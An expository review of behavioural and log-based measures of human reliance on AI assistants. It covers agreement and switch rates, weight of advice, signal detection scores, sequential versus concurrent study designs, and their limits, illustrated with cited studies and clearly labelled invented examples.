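# Behavioral and log-based measures of how people rely on AI assistants

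## Reliance as behavior and the records it leaves

Reliance on an AI assistant is the use a person makes of its output in a decision or a piece of work. Because reliance is behavior, researchers can observe it. They record how often people give the same answer as the AI, how often people drop their own answer for the AI's, how many suggestions programmers accept, how much of a machine-written draft remains after editing, and whether anyone opened the source. All of these measures start from an interaction trace, the time-stamped record of what the user and the system did. Most of them come from experiments in which a person chooses between a few options with advice from a machine. Researchers have extended them to chatbots and writing tools more recently, and those uses are much less settled.

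### One click, several explanations

Suppose an insurance clerk has to pay or refuse a claim for water damage. An assistant in the margin of the form suggests "pay". The clerk clicks Accept, and the software logs two events, the display of the suggestion at 14:02:31 and its acceptance at 14:02:39.

The clerk's click after eight seconds has several possible explanations. She may trust the assistant because it has done well on similar claims. She may have had forty claims left and half an hour to finish them, and would have accepted almost anything. She may have read the claim and decided to pay it before she saw the assistant's matching suggestion, in which case the assistant didn't change her decision. Or she may have checked the policy's clause on burst pipes before she clicked. Her manager would want to praise her if she had checked the clause and talk to her if she had rushed, but the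 same two lines would appear in the log either way.

Further records would distinguish some of these cases. If the software had prompted her for her own decision before displaying the suggestion, the log would show whether she already agreed with it. A log of opened documents would show whether she checked the policy, unless she used a paper copy. A short interval between the suggestion and her response could reflect either haste or ready agreement. Logs don't record trust directly, so someone has to ask her about it.

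Mistaking agreement for reliance is the confusion that most affects published numbers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a score based on accepting or rejecting the AI's output cannot separate explicit reliance from a user's own judgment that happens to match. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man. In one condition, participants first answered unaided and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. Their first answers matched the AI's 89.38% of the time when the AI was right and 25.58% of the time when it was wrong. Participants had not yet seen any advice, so a measure that counted matches would have wrongly attributed these answers to the AI's influence. The overlap will vary with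 the task. People are good at this one, and on problems they find hard, fewer of their first answers would match those of a correct AI.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance an action

Everyday speech and some of the research treat trust and reliance as the same thing. The usual source for the distinction is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery. They borrow a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behavior as far as circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is the attitude of expecting that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, and trust does not always lead to it. An operator may trust an automatic controller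 and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance independently of trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of recent experiments, that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) identifies two errors that researchers can make if they ignore the gap between trust and reliance. (XAI means explainable AI, systems that give users some account of their reasoning.) Researchers who only use questionnaires may conclude that people will use a system because they say they trust it, while those who only observe behavior may conclude that people trust a system because they use it.

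Scharowski and colleagues illustrate the difference between trust and reliance with two studies from 2019. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction, and reported that explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that the explanation interface made no difference to it. These results seem to contradict each other if both studies measured trust, but they may be compatible if Lai and Tan measured reliance instead. The tasks also differed, however, and two studies cannot settle which difference mattered. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but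 were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Studying both reliance behavior and users' beliefs about the AI requires measuring each separately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used a sequence of 30 decision problems and asked users after each one how helpful they believed the AI to be. Each problem therefore has both a rating and a record of behavior, and neither has to substitute for the other.

### Relying too much and too little

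Over-reliance conventionally means using AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. The older terms in the automation literature, misuse and disuse, are somewhat broader. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misplaced trust. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

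The conventional definition of over-reliance has at least two alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues use a broader one that also includes delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. They maintain that over-reliance is an act, not a feeling, such as a programmer accepting generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a narrower definition from earlier work, under which a person over-relies only if they follow a wrong suggestion and would have chosen better alone. A clerk who follows an assistant's wrong advice to pay a claim, and would have paid it anyway, over-relies by the conventional definition but not by the narrower one. To apply the narrower definition, a researcher needs evidence of what the clerk would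 have done without the assistant.

Every version also needs a ground truth, the answer the researcher treats as correct, and for some tasks nobody can supply one.

### Sequential and concurrent designs

The timing of the advice determines whether there is evidence of the person's unaided decision. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) defines the two main arrangements. In a sequential design, the person decides independently, then sees the AI's advice and may revise. Decision scientists call this the judge-advisor system, with the human as judge. In a concurrent design, the advice appears with the problem, and the person answers once.

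Other papers use different names for the same pair. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls them human-first and AI-first workflows, and *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, calls them two-step and one-step workflows. Steyvers and Kumar add two variants: on-demand designs, which show the advice only if the person asks for it, and time-delayed designs, which show it after a wait.

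*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a sequential design. In each trial, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language and had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, which gave the researchers some assurance that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again. Each trial therefore records an initial answer, the AI's advice and a final answer, with a confidence rating for each answer.

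A concurrent trial does not record an initial answer, so it cannot show whether a person changed their mind. This is the main reason most research on appropriate reliance, which conventionally means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, uses sequential designs. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and 4 a concurrent one, with some using both. These proportions may not represent the whole field, because the review included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require an initial answer. Asking for an initial answer may also change how people use the advice.

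An experiment with ChatGPT shows the value of recording people's answers before they use the assistant. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, with five possible answers to each. The 39 people in the sequential group scored 38.46% on average before they had access to ChatGPT and 66.67% afterwards, so the researchers could measure the change in the same people. The concurrent group scored 48.78% but had no starting score, so the researchers could compare it only with the unaided score of a separate control group, which was 33.00%.

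The record was also incomplete, because participants could skip the first answer and go straight to the assisted version. ChatGPT's responses were accurate throughout, so nobody could follow it into an error, and the experiment could not measure over-reliance. The researchers also removed 17 of the original 150 participants for inconsistent responses, such as reporting that they had used ChatGPT when they had run none of its prompts, or the reverse. These mismatches suggest that self-reports are an unreliable substitute for logs of actual use.

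### Other traces, and where to find them

A complete set of answers doesn't show whether the user saw the advice. Kokje and colleagues call the system's output "advice" only if it appeared on the participant's screen, and otherwise call it a "prediction". The distinction matters when users can choose whether to look. In their on-demand experiment, participants asked for the AI's prediction in only 26.51% of trials. Without a record of those requests, an analyst would treat the other trials as cases where people had taken or refused advice.

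More detailed logs record what people do between receiving advice and giving a final answer. Liu and colleagues had 77 participants install a browser extension that logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, keypresses, copying, pasting, highlighting and deletions, along with their prompts and switches to other tabs. It also logged idleness, defined as three seconds without input. They argue that these data are needed because final outcomes cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", such as whether the clerk checked a suggested clause or accepted it by reflex. That is true of final outcomes, but keystrokes alone cannot show whether a clerk who pauses for three seconds is reading the suggestion closely or listening to a colleague.

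Product logs, the records a software company keeps while people do their ordinary work, tend to be strong where experiments are weak. A code assistant's log can hold every suggestion displayed, every acceptance, and often what later happened to the accepted text. But nobody asked the programmer beforehand what she would have written, and there is seldom an answer key to check the suggestions against. The table shows the typical case, and individual studies differ from it.

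| Record | Sequential experiment | Concurrent experiment | Product log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | Yes | No | Rarely |
| AI advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company keeps the text |
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Sometimes; users may finish the work elsewhere |
| Ground truth | Usually | Usually | Rarely |
| Clicks and keystrokes | If researchers log them | If researchers log them | In part, inside the product |
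| Acceptance events | If the interface has an accept button | If the interface has an accept button | Yes |
| Later edits | Rarely | Rarely | Often, for a limited time |

### An example with 100 decisions

In a hypothetical study with a sequential design and a known ground truth, a user makes 100 decisions, each with two options. The user's initial answer and the AI's answer are both right in 55 decisions, only the user is right in 10, only the AI is right in 25, and neither is right in 10. The user never changes an answer that matches the AI's. The user switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 25 cases where only the AI was right, and in 4 of the 10 where only the user was right.

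| User's initial answer | AI's advice | User's final answer | Decisions (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **100** |

Raees and Papangelis list eight possible combinations of initial answer, advice and final answer. Two don't occur here because this user never changes an answer that matches the AI's advice. That includes cases where the user and the AI are both wrong, since a question with two options has only one wrong answer.

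Alone, the user is right in 55 + 10 decisions, or 65%. The AI is right in 55 + 25, or 80%, and the assisted user in 55 + 6 + 15, or 76%. With the AI's advice, the user corrects 15 errors and makes 4 new ones, a net gain of 11 points that still leaves the user 4 points behind the AI.

Suppose the same user had made the same final choices in a concurrent design. The first column disappears, and six rows shrink to four. The 55 decisions that the user had right from the start merge with the 15 that the AI corrected, giving 70 in which both the advice and the final answer are correct. The 10 errors that the user would have made anyway merge with the 4 that the AI caused, giving 14 in which both are wrong. Under the conventional definition, all 14 are over-reliance. The narrow definition covers only the 4 cases in which the user would have done better alone, and these can't be identified from a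 concurrent record. A product log would usually also lack the columns for right and wrong, leaving only a list of suggestions that the user accepted or passed over.

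## Measures taken from research on automation and advice

Researchers measured people's reliance on machines long before chatbots existed. They recorded how long plant operators left a controller on automatic and how inspectors responded to alarms. In experiments on advice, they calculated how far people moved an estimate toward someone else's. Studies of AI assistants have adopted these measures and much of the vocabulary. Most of the measures suit a device that repeats one task with an error rate the researcher knows, so they are harder to interpret for an assistant that does many different tasks and whose error rate is unknown.

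### Time under automatic control

The simplest measure suits a machine with a switch. If an operator can run a process by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, then

use rate = time under automatic control ÷ time in which automatic control was available.

Suppose an operator supervises three controllers for an hour. She leaves one on automatic the whole time, runs another on automatic for half an hour and never switches the third to automatic. Automatic control accounts for 90 of the 180 controller-minutes, a use rate of 50%. If an experiment consists of separate trials, researchers can count trials instead of minutes.

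Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied this choice in a simulated pasteurization plant. Over four experiments, operators divided the work between themselves and the automatic controllers, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In the second experiment, a time series model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The third experiment introduced different faults, and the same kind of model again described what operators did.

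Those high percentages measure the fit of the whole model, which included self-confidence and personal bias as well as trust. Models of this type can also use earlier values in a series to predict later ones, so part of the fit may reflect people leaving the switch where it was.

Trust alone is a much weaker predictor of reliance. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) reviewed studies that measured both trust and "dependence", her term for acting on a system's recommendation or using automation. The overall correlation was .13, or less than 2% of the variance, although one experiment by Muir and Moray found a correlation of .71. In Patton's first experiment, a simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. Making the task harder did not change how much they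 used it. In her second experiment, where people had to detect hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels.

A use rate does not show whether the operator chose well. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators of a simulated pasteurization system did before severe accidents. When disturbances affected their ability to control the system by hand, very few switched to automatic control, even when staying with manual control led to a catastrophic failure. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual. Both behaviors would produce a low use rate, but only the first was a mistake. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what each mode of control could have achieved at that moment, which is feasible in a simulation because the researcher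 decides what goes wrong and when.

The standard terms for these mistakes come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. They define use as voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Counting the wrong answers people accept captures only part of misuse, because an operator who has stopped watching a controller may be misusing it even when nothing goes wrong. Some studies therefore compare how often operators check with how often they need to.

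Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. This matters for workplace data. If an insurer makes its claims assistant compulsory, the use rate will be 100% because of the insurer's policy, not because the clerks chose to use it.

Some current systems can still be switched on and off. Patton suggests measuring dependence on a self-driving car by how often the system is active without the driver correcting its steering or braking. An assistant in the margin of a claims form may stay on all day whether or not the clerk looks at it, so the time it is on doesn't measure her reliance. The share of claims on which she asks for help is a closer equivalent to time under automatic control, but it doesn't measure what she did with the answers. Asking a question doesn't hand over the task,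 as selecting automatic control does for a plant operator.

### Alarms that sound and alarms that stay silent

An alarm can affect behavior without sounding. An inspector may stop a production line because a warning light comes on, and may also skip a manual check because the light is off. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), gives these responses separate names. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. As rates, they are

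compliance = alarms acted on ÷ alarms sounded

reliance (in Meyer's sense) = silent periods without precautions ÷ silent periods.

The distinction came from an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Participants partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout.

Compliance and reliance are scored separately because different errors lower them. According to Patton, operators who have heard many false alarms respond more slowly or not at all, which lowers compliance. Missed events lower reliance, because the operator learns that silence does not guarantee safety. The effects may overlap, since someone who no longer believes an alarm also has less reason to believe its silence. Designers trade one kind of error for the other when they set the alarm's threshold,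 since a lower threshold catches more faults but also produces more false alarms.

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who ignore how rare the condition is when they set the alarm threshold. Suppose an alarm screens 10,000 machine parts, of which 100 are faulty, and sounds for 95% of the faulty parts and 5% of the good ones. It produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of alarms indicate a fault. When the alarm stays silent, it is correct for 9,405 of 9,410 parts. An inspector who skips many alarms and relaxes completely when the alarm is silent has low compliance and high reliance. Both could be sensible, depending on how serious a missed fault would be. A single score combining compliance and reliance would hide the difference between them.

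AI studies generally use "reliance" for both responses, partly because many AI aids have no silent state. A classifier that labels hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive gives an answer for every review, and neither label is obviously an alarm. But combining the two responses loses information when one answer calls for action and the other doesn't. For example, an aid might read 100 X-rays and report a fracture in 20. One radiologist accepts all 80 negative reports and 10 of the 20 positive ones, while another accepts 72 of the negatives and 18 of the positives. Each matches the aid on 90 images, but the first ignores half of the reported fractures and the second ignores a tenth.

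Reliance in Meyer's sense is also hard to find in product logs. A writer may skip proofreading a paragraph because the grammar checker underlined nothing, and a programmer may skip a test because the assistant flagged no problems, but neither omission leaves an event to count. An analyst would have to define a period in which the tool gave no warnings and then look for precautions the person didn't take.

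### Willingness to follow and ability to discriminate

Signal detection theory came into psychology in the 1950s from engineering work on radar. It describes an observer who decides, on each of many trials, whether a faint signal is present. Reporting a signal that is there is a hit, and reporting one that isn't there is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the number of hits divided by the number of trials with a signal. The false alarm rate F is the number of false alarms divided by the number of trials without one.

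To apply this to AI advice, a researcher can treat right advice as the signal and following it as the report. H is then the share of right advice that the user follows, and F is the share of wrong advice that the user follows. (A researcher could equally treat the AI's errors as the signal, so it is worth checking which way round a study has defined its terms.)

The theory pictures each piece of advice as leaving the user with an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to leave a stronger impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap. In the simplest version, the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, and the user follows any advice whose impression exceeds a personal cutoff. Two numbers then describe the user:

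d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for someone who is ready to follow advice and positive for someone who is reluctant to.

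We can compare the insurance clerk in three situations: at the start, after her manager has urged her to use the assistant more, and after she has instead been trained on the errors it tends to make.

| Clerk (invented figures) | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0 |
| After the manager's urging | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| After training | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0 |

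The urging and the training both raise the share of right advice she follows from 69% to 84%. After the urging, she also follows half of the wrong advice. She has lowered her cutoff but is no better at telling good advice from bad, so d′ has not changed. After the training, she follows less of the wrong advice than before, and d′ doubles.

Accuracy would not reliably separate these changes. If every claim has two possible outcomes, rejecting wrong advice gives the right decision. When half of the assistant's advice is right, the clerk is right 69% of the time at first, 67% after the manager's urging and 84% after training. When 80% of the advice is right, the figures are 69%, 77% and 84%. With the better assistant, following more advice indiscriminately improves her decisions. A company that saw this improvement after a redesign might conclude that its users had become better judges of the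 advice, when they had only become more willing to take it.

Research on alarms, where the signal is the fault itself, can use the criterion to measure compliance and reliance against a baseline. Suppose an inspector's criterion, c, is 0.2 with no alarm system, −0.4 when an alarm sounds and 0.5 when an installed alarm is silent. Compliance is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6, the extent to which the alarm makes her readier to report a fault. Reliance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, the extent to which silence makes her less ready. Measuring from the baseline removes her existing tendency to report faults, which a raw rate of agreement would include.

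These scores require many trials. If a user never follows wrong advice, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of trials, and does the same for hits. With 10 pieces of wrong advice, F becomes 0.5/11 and z(F) is −1.69. With 100, F becomes 0.5/101 and z(F) is −2.58. The same perfect record therefore produces a higher d′ in a longer experiment.

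The formulas also don't specify what counts as following the AI. In a table like the one for the 100 decisions, a researcher could calculate H and F from all the decisions or only from those in which the user first disagreed with the AI, and the results would differ. If every final decision that matches the AI's advice counts as following, d′ partly reflects how well the user can do the task alone.

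### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, people can follow advice part of the way. In judge-advisor experiments, researchers calculate

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose someone first estimates 100 and the advice is 160. If her final estimate is 130, she has moved 30 of the 60 units toward the advice, a weight of 0.5. A final estimate of 175 overshoots the advice and gives 75/60, or 1.25. If the advice is also 100, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, whatever her final estimate is.

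*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the measure to test whether people discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and estimated again. Those whose final answer was accurate entered a raffle for $10. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average estimate of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below the man's true weight. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 (standard deviation 0.37) when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 (0.35) when it was attributed to people.

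Only the label differed, so the quality of the advice cannot explain the gap. The gap appeared again when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Comparing two AI systems that give different advice would not support the same conclusion, since people might move further toward the one with more plausible figures.

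The weight of 0.45 measures how far participants moved toward the advice. Judging whether they moved the right amount requires separate evidence about the quality of the advice and their own ability. Earlier research suggests that someone advised by one randomly chosen person should generally average the two estimates, a weight of 0.5, but that people tend to move only 30–35% of the way. In this experiment, the advice pooled 415 estimates and was almost exactly right, so participants would usually have done best to adopt it outright. Logg and colleagues therefore describe both groups as giving the advice too little weight. If the advice had been poor, 0.45 could have been far too much.

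Some AI studies use a version of the formula with absolute values. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among existing measures of reliance, along with one that divides the final answer's distance from the advice by the initial answer's distance from it. The ordinary formula gives a negative weight to someone who moves away from the advice, but the version with absolute values makes that weight positive.

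| Initial | Advice | Final | Weight of advice | With absolute values | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 130 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 160 | 175 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 160 | 70 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | Any | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

The person who ends at 70 has moved 30 units away from the advice, but the absolute version gives her the same score as the person who moved 30 units toward it. The remaining distance to the advice distinguishes the two.

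Values below 0 or above 1 are hard to interpret, and researchers often truncate them. Logg and colleagues followed earlier work in setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. This treats someone who overshoots the advice as having adopted it exactly, and someone who moves away from it as having ignored it. Truncation also limits the extreme values that small denominators can produce. A person who first says 159, receives advice of 160 and ends at 165 has a weight of 6, although all three figures are close together. If nine other people each have a weight of 0.3, the mean for the ten is 0.87. The mean falls to 0.37 if the extreme value is truncated and to 0.30 if it is excluded. A paper that doesn't state how it handled such values omits a choice that could change its result.

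Excluding the undefined cases also removes the people who already agreed with the advice, so the study describes only those who disagreed. Advice can make people in both groups more confident without changing their estimates, and the weight of advice would not reflect this. Logg and colleagues measured confidence by asking participants how likely their estimates were to be within 10 pounds of the true figure. Mean confidence rose from 71.30 to 79.91 out of 100 after advice from an algorithm, and from 70.62 to 75.10 after the same advice from people.

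Groups that use advice differently can also have the same mean weight. For example, two groups of ten people might all start with an estimate of 100 and receive advice of 160. In the first group, everyone moves to 130. In the second, five people stay at 100 and five adopt 160. Both groups have a mean weight of 0.5, but nobody in the second combined the two estimates. If the true value is 130, everyone in the first group is right and everyone in the second is off by 30. If the true value is 160, the average error is 30 in both groups, but in the second, five people are right and five are off by 60.

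The standard deviation can hint at whether an average hides a split between people who ignore advice and people who adopt it. It would be about 0.29 if weights were distributed evenly between 0 and 1, and about 0.50 if every weight were either 0 or 1 and the mean were 0.45. The 0.37 that Logg and colleagues report for algorithmic advice is between the two, which suggests that many participants were toward one end or the other. Reporting the shares of people who ignored the advice, moved part of the way and adopted it would show whether they were.

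People may also revise an estimate because someone asks them twice. A group that answers twice without advice would show how much estimates change for this reason. This is a smaller problem in the photograph experiment, which compared two groups that had the same opportunity to reconsider.

Logg and colleagues did not use weight of advice when they compared an algorithm's estimate with a participant's own, because the measure records how far people move from their own estimate toward advice. Instead, they had 403 people choose which of the two estimates would determine their bonus. This choice may reflect something different from weight of advice. Logg and colleagues point out that people can recognize that another judgment is probably better and still prefer to follow their own.

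### What does not carry over to general-purpose assistants

Some AI tools still resemble the machines for which researchers developed these measures. Campagner and colleagues analyzed four medical studies, including work with X-rays and ECGs, in which 330 clinicians made over 15,000 decisions. An aid that classifies X-rays performs much the same task each time, and its answer is easy to compare with the clinician's. A general-purpose assistant differs in several ways that affect how the measures are calculated.

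Automation experiments repeat nearly identical events, so it makes sense to calculate one hit rate and one false alarm rate from a hundred trials, but a chatbot user may ask about a recipe and then about a tax return. Suppose she follows 93% of the correct cooking advice and 69% of the incorrect, because a mistake matters little. She is wary of tax advice and follows 31% of the correct and 7% of the incorrect. Her d′ is 0.98 in each subject. Pooling equal numbers of questions from the two gives a hit rate of 0.62, a false alarm rate of 0.38 and a d′ of 0.61. The pooled d′ makes her look like a poorer judge of advice than she is in either subject, because she sensibly applies different standards to them.

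Researchers in the older experiments also knew how often the machine would fail, in many cases because they had set the rate themselves. A chatbot's error rate varies with the subject and the wording of the question, and it can change when the company updates the model. It is difficult to apply labels such as misuse and disuse without knowing this rate. Suppose a clerk is right 80% of the time alone and can't tell good advice from bad. She should follow an assistant that is right 95% of the time but not one that is right 60% of the time, though her log could look the same in both cases.

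Finally, an alarm either sounds or doesn't, and an advisor in a typical estimation experiment gives one number, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that the output of language models can be partly correct or subjective, and that it arrives in conversation. Even a numerical answer may be a range or change during the conversation. If the assistant suggests "somewhere between 140 and 170" and the user moves from 100 to 130, her weight of advice is 0.75 against the lower figure and 0.43 against the higher. If it first suggests 160 and lowers this to 130 when she objects, the same move gives a weight of 0.5 against the first figure and 1 against the last, although she may have influenced the assistant more than it influenced her.

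In longer text, even the number of events to count is uncertain. Suppose the assistant drafts a letter to a policyholder with five factual statements, four right and one wrong. The clerk deletes one of the right statements and sends the rest. If the whole letter counts as one piece of advice, she followed advice that contained an error. If each statement counts separately, she followed three of the four right pieces of advice and the only wrong one. Someone who divided the same letter into eight statements would get different rates again.

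## Agreement rates and switch rates

Many experiments on AI advice avoid the problem of deciding what to count by asking questions with a few fixed answers. A final answer then either matches the AI's or doesn't, and researchers can calculate

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

switch rate = initial disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements.

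Raees and Papangelis count eight studies that measured agreement rates and eight that measured switch rates, and these studies often measured both. Their review left out studies that measured only agreement or switching, so both measures are probably more common than these counts suggest.

In the example with 100 decisions, the user and the AI gave the same answer from the start in 65 cases, 55 right and 10 wrong. They disagreed at first in the other 35, and the user switched to the AI's answer in 19 of those. The agreement rate is therefore (65 + 19)/100, or 84%, and the switch rate is 19/35, or 54%.

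### Agreement by coincidence

A user who never looked at the AI's advice would still have agreed with it in 65 of the 100 decisions. An agreement rate of 84% therefore sounds like heavy reliance, but the advice changed at most 19 answers. If the user never abandons an answer that the AI shares, the two rates are related by

agreement rate = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch rate.

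The agreement rate here is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.54 = 0.84. It changes whenever initial agreement changes, even if the user treats the advice the same way.

Suppose the user is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, each question has k options, and the two make their errors independently. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, then

initial agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1).

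The table holds the switch rate at 50% and varies the other quantities.

| User's accuracy alone | AI's accuracy | Options | Initial agreement | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 80% | 2 | 59% | 80% |
| 65% | 95% | 2 | 64% | 82% |
| 90% | 80% | 2 | 74% | 87% |
| 65% | 80% | 16 | 52% | 76% |

Making the task easier raises agreement the most, because a user who is usually right will usually match an AI that is usually right. A more accurate AI also raises agreement, provided the user does better than chance. Adding answer options beyond two lowers agreement, because two wrong answers can then differ. This effect is much stronger when both the user and the AI are guessing. With two options, they would match half the time, and a 50% switch rate would bring agreement to 75%. With 16 options, they would match about 6% of the time, and the same switch rate would bring agreement to only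 53%.

Users and AIs seldom make errors independently. In the 100 decisions, the user is right 65% of the time and the AI 80%, so independent errors would produce 59 initial matches. The actual number is 65 because the two tend to fail on the same cases. An AI that makes humanlike mistakes will have a higher agreement rate than an equally accurate AI that makes less humanlike ones, even if users ignore the advice of both.

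### The two rates in the same experiments

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, calculated agreement and switch rates for 1,994 people who predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates. Participants read about a dater and the person they had met, predicted whether the dater would want to meet again, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then revise their own. Some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same dates and the same model predictions, so differences between the groups could not come from the quality of the advice.

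In the first 20 decisions, participants told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more than the others did. Stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variance in agreement rates and 6.1% of the variance in switch rates. Participants then learned their own score and the model's score, which was 80% for everyone. Over the remaining 20 decisions, stated accuracy accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in agreement rates and 1.4% in switch rates. Offering some participants a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference to either rate.

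The effect on agreement was smaller in both halves, as the formula predicts. If initial agreement is 65%, a rise of 10 points in the switch rate adds only 3.5 points to the agreement rate. The same pattern appears in Yin and colleagues' later analysis of people whose own accuracy in the first half was above the model's stated accuracy but below the 80% it achieved. The table gives the change from the first half to the second. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if feedback had no effect.

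| Stated accuracy and pay | People | Change in agreement rate | Change in switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, flat fee | 75 | +3.5 points (p = .014) | +15.0 points (p < .001) |
| 60%, with bonus | 71 | +0.5 points (p = .721) | +11.0 points (p = .006) |
| 70%, flat fee | 14 | +3.2 points (p = .375) | +22.7 points (p = .302) |
| 70%, with bonus | 16 | +5.0 points (p = .037) | +22.2 points (p = .066) |

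The agreement rates alone suggest that feedback had no effect on the 71 people in the second row. The order of the dates was also unbalanced in that group, with 63.4% having one set first and 36.6% the other, so coincidental agreement could have hidden some of the change if people matched the model more easily on one set. In the last row, only the smaller change is significant. Switch rates are noisier because each person's rate comes only from the decisions in which they initially disagreed with the model, which may be just a few out of 20.

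Yin and colleagues also tested how the accuracy people observe affects agreement and switch rates. Models with different accuracy make different predictions, which would also change how often people agree with them by coincidence. So in an experiment with 1,042 people, they varied the model's accuracy (55%, 80% or 100%) only in the first 20 decisions and compared people on the last 20, when everyone saw the same predictions. Observed accuracy affected both rates, but the statistical evidence was again far stronger for switching. Among people told that the model was 50% accurate, p was .032 for agreement and about 3 in a billion for switching.

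In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 trials, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was correct on similar people. These participants switched to the AI's prediction more often overall (p = .035), mainly when its confidence was above 80%, but their final accuracy did not detectably improve.

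The extra switching did not help much because the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. When the AI's confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so there were few answers to correct. When its confidence was low, participants' own answers were no better than the AI's.

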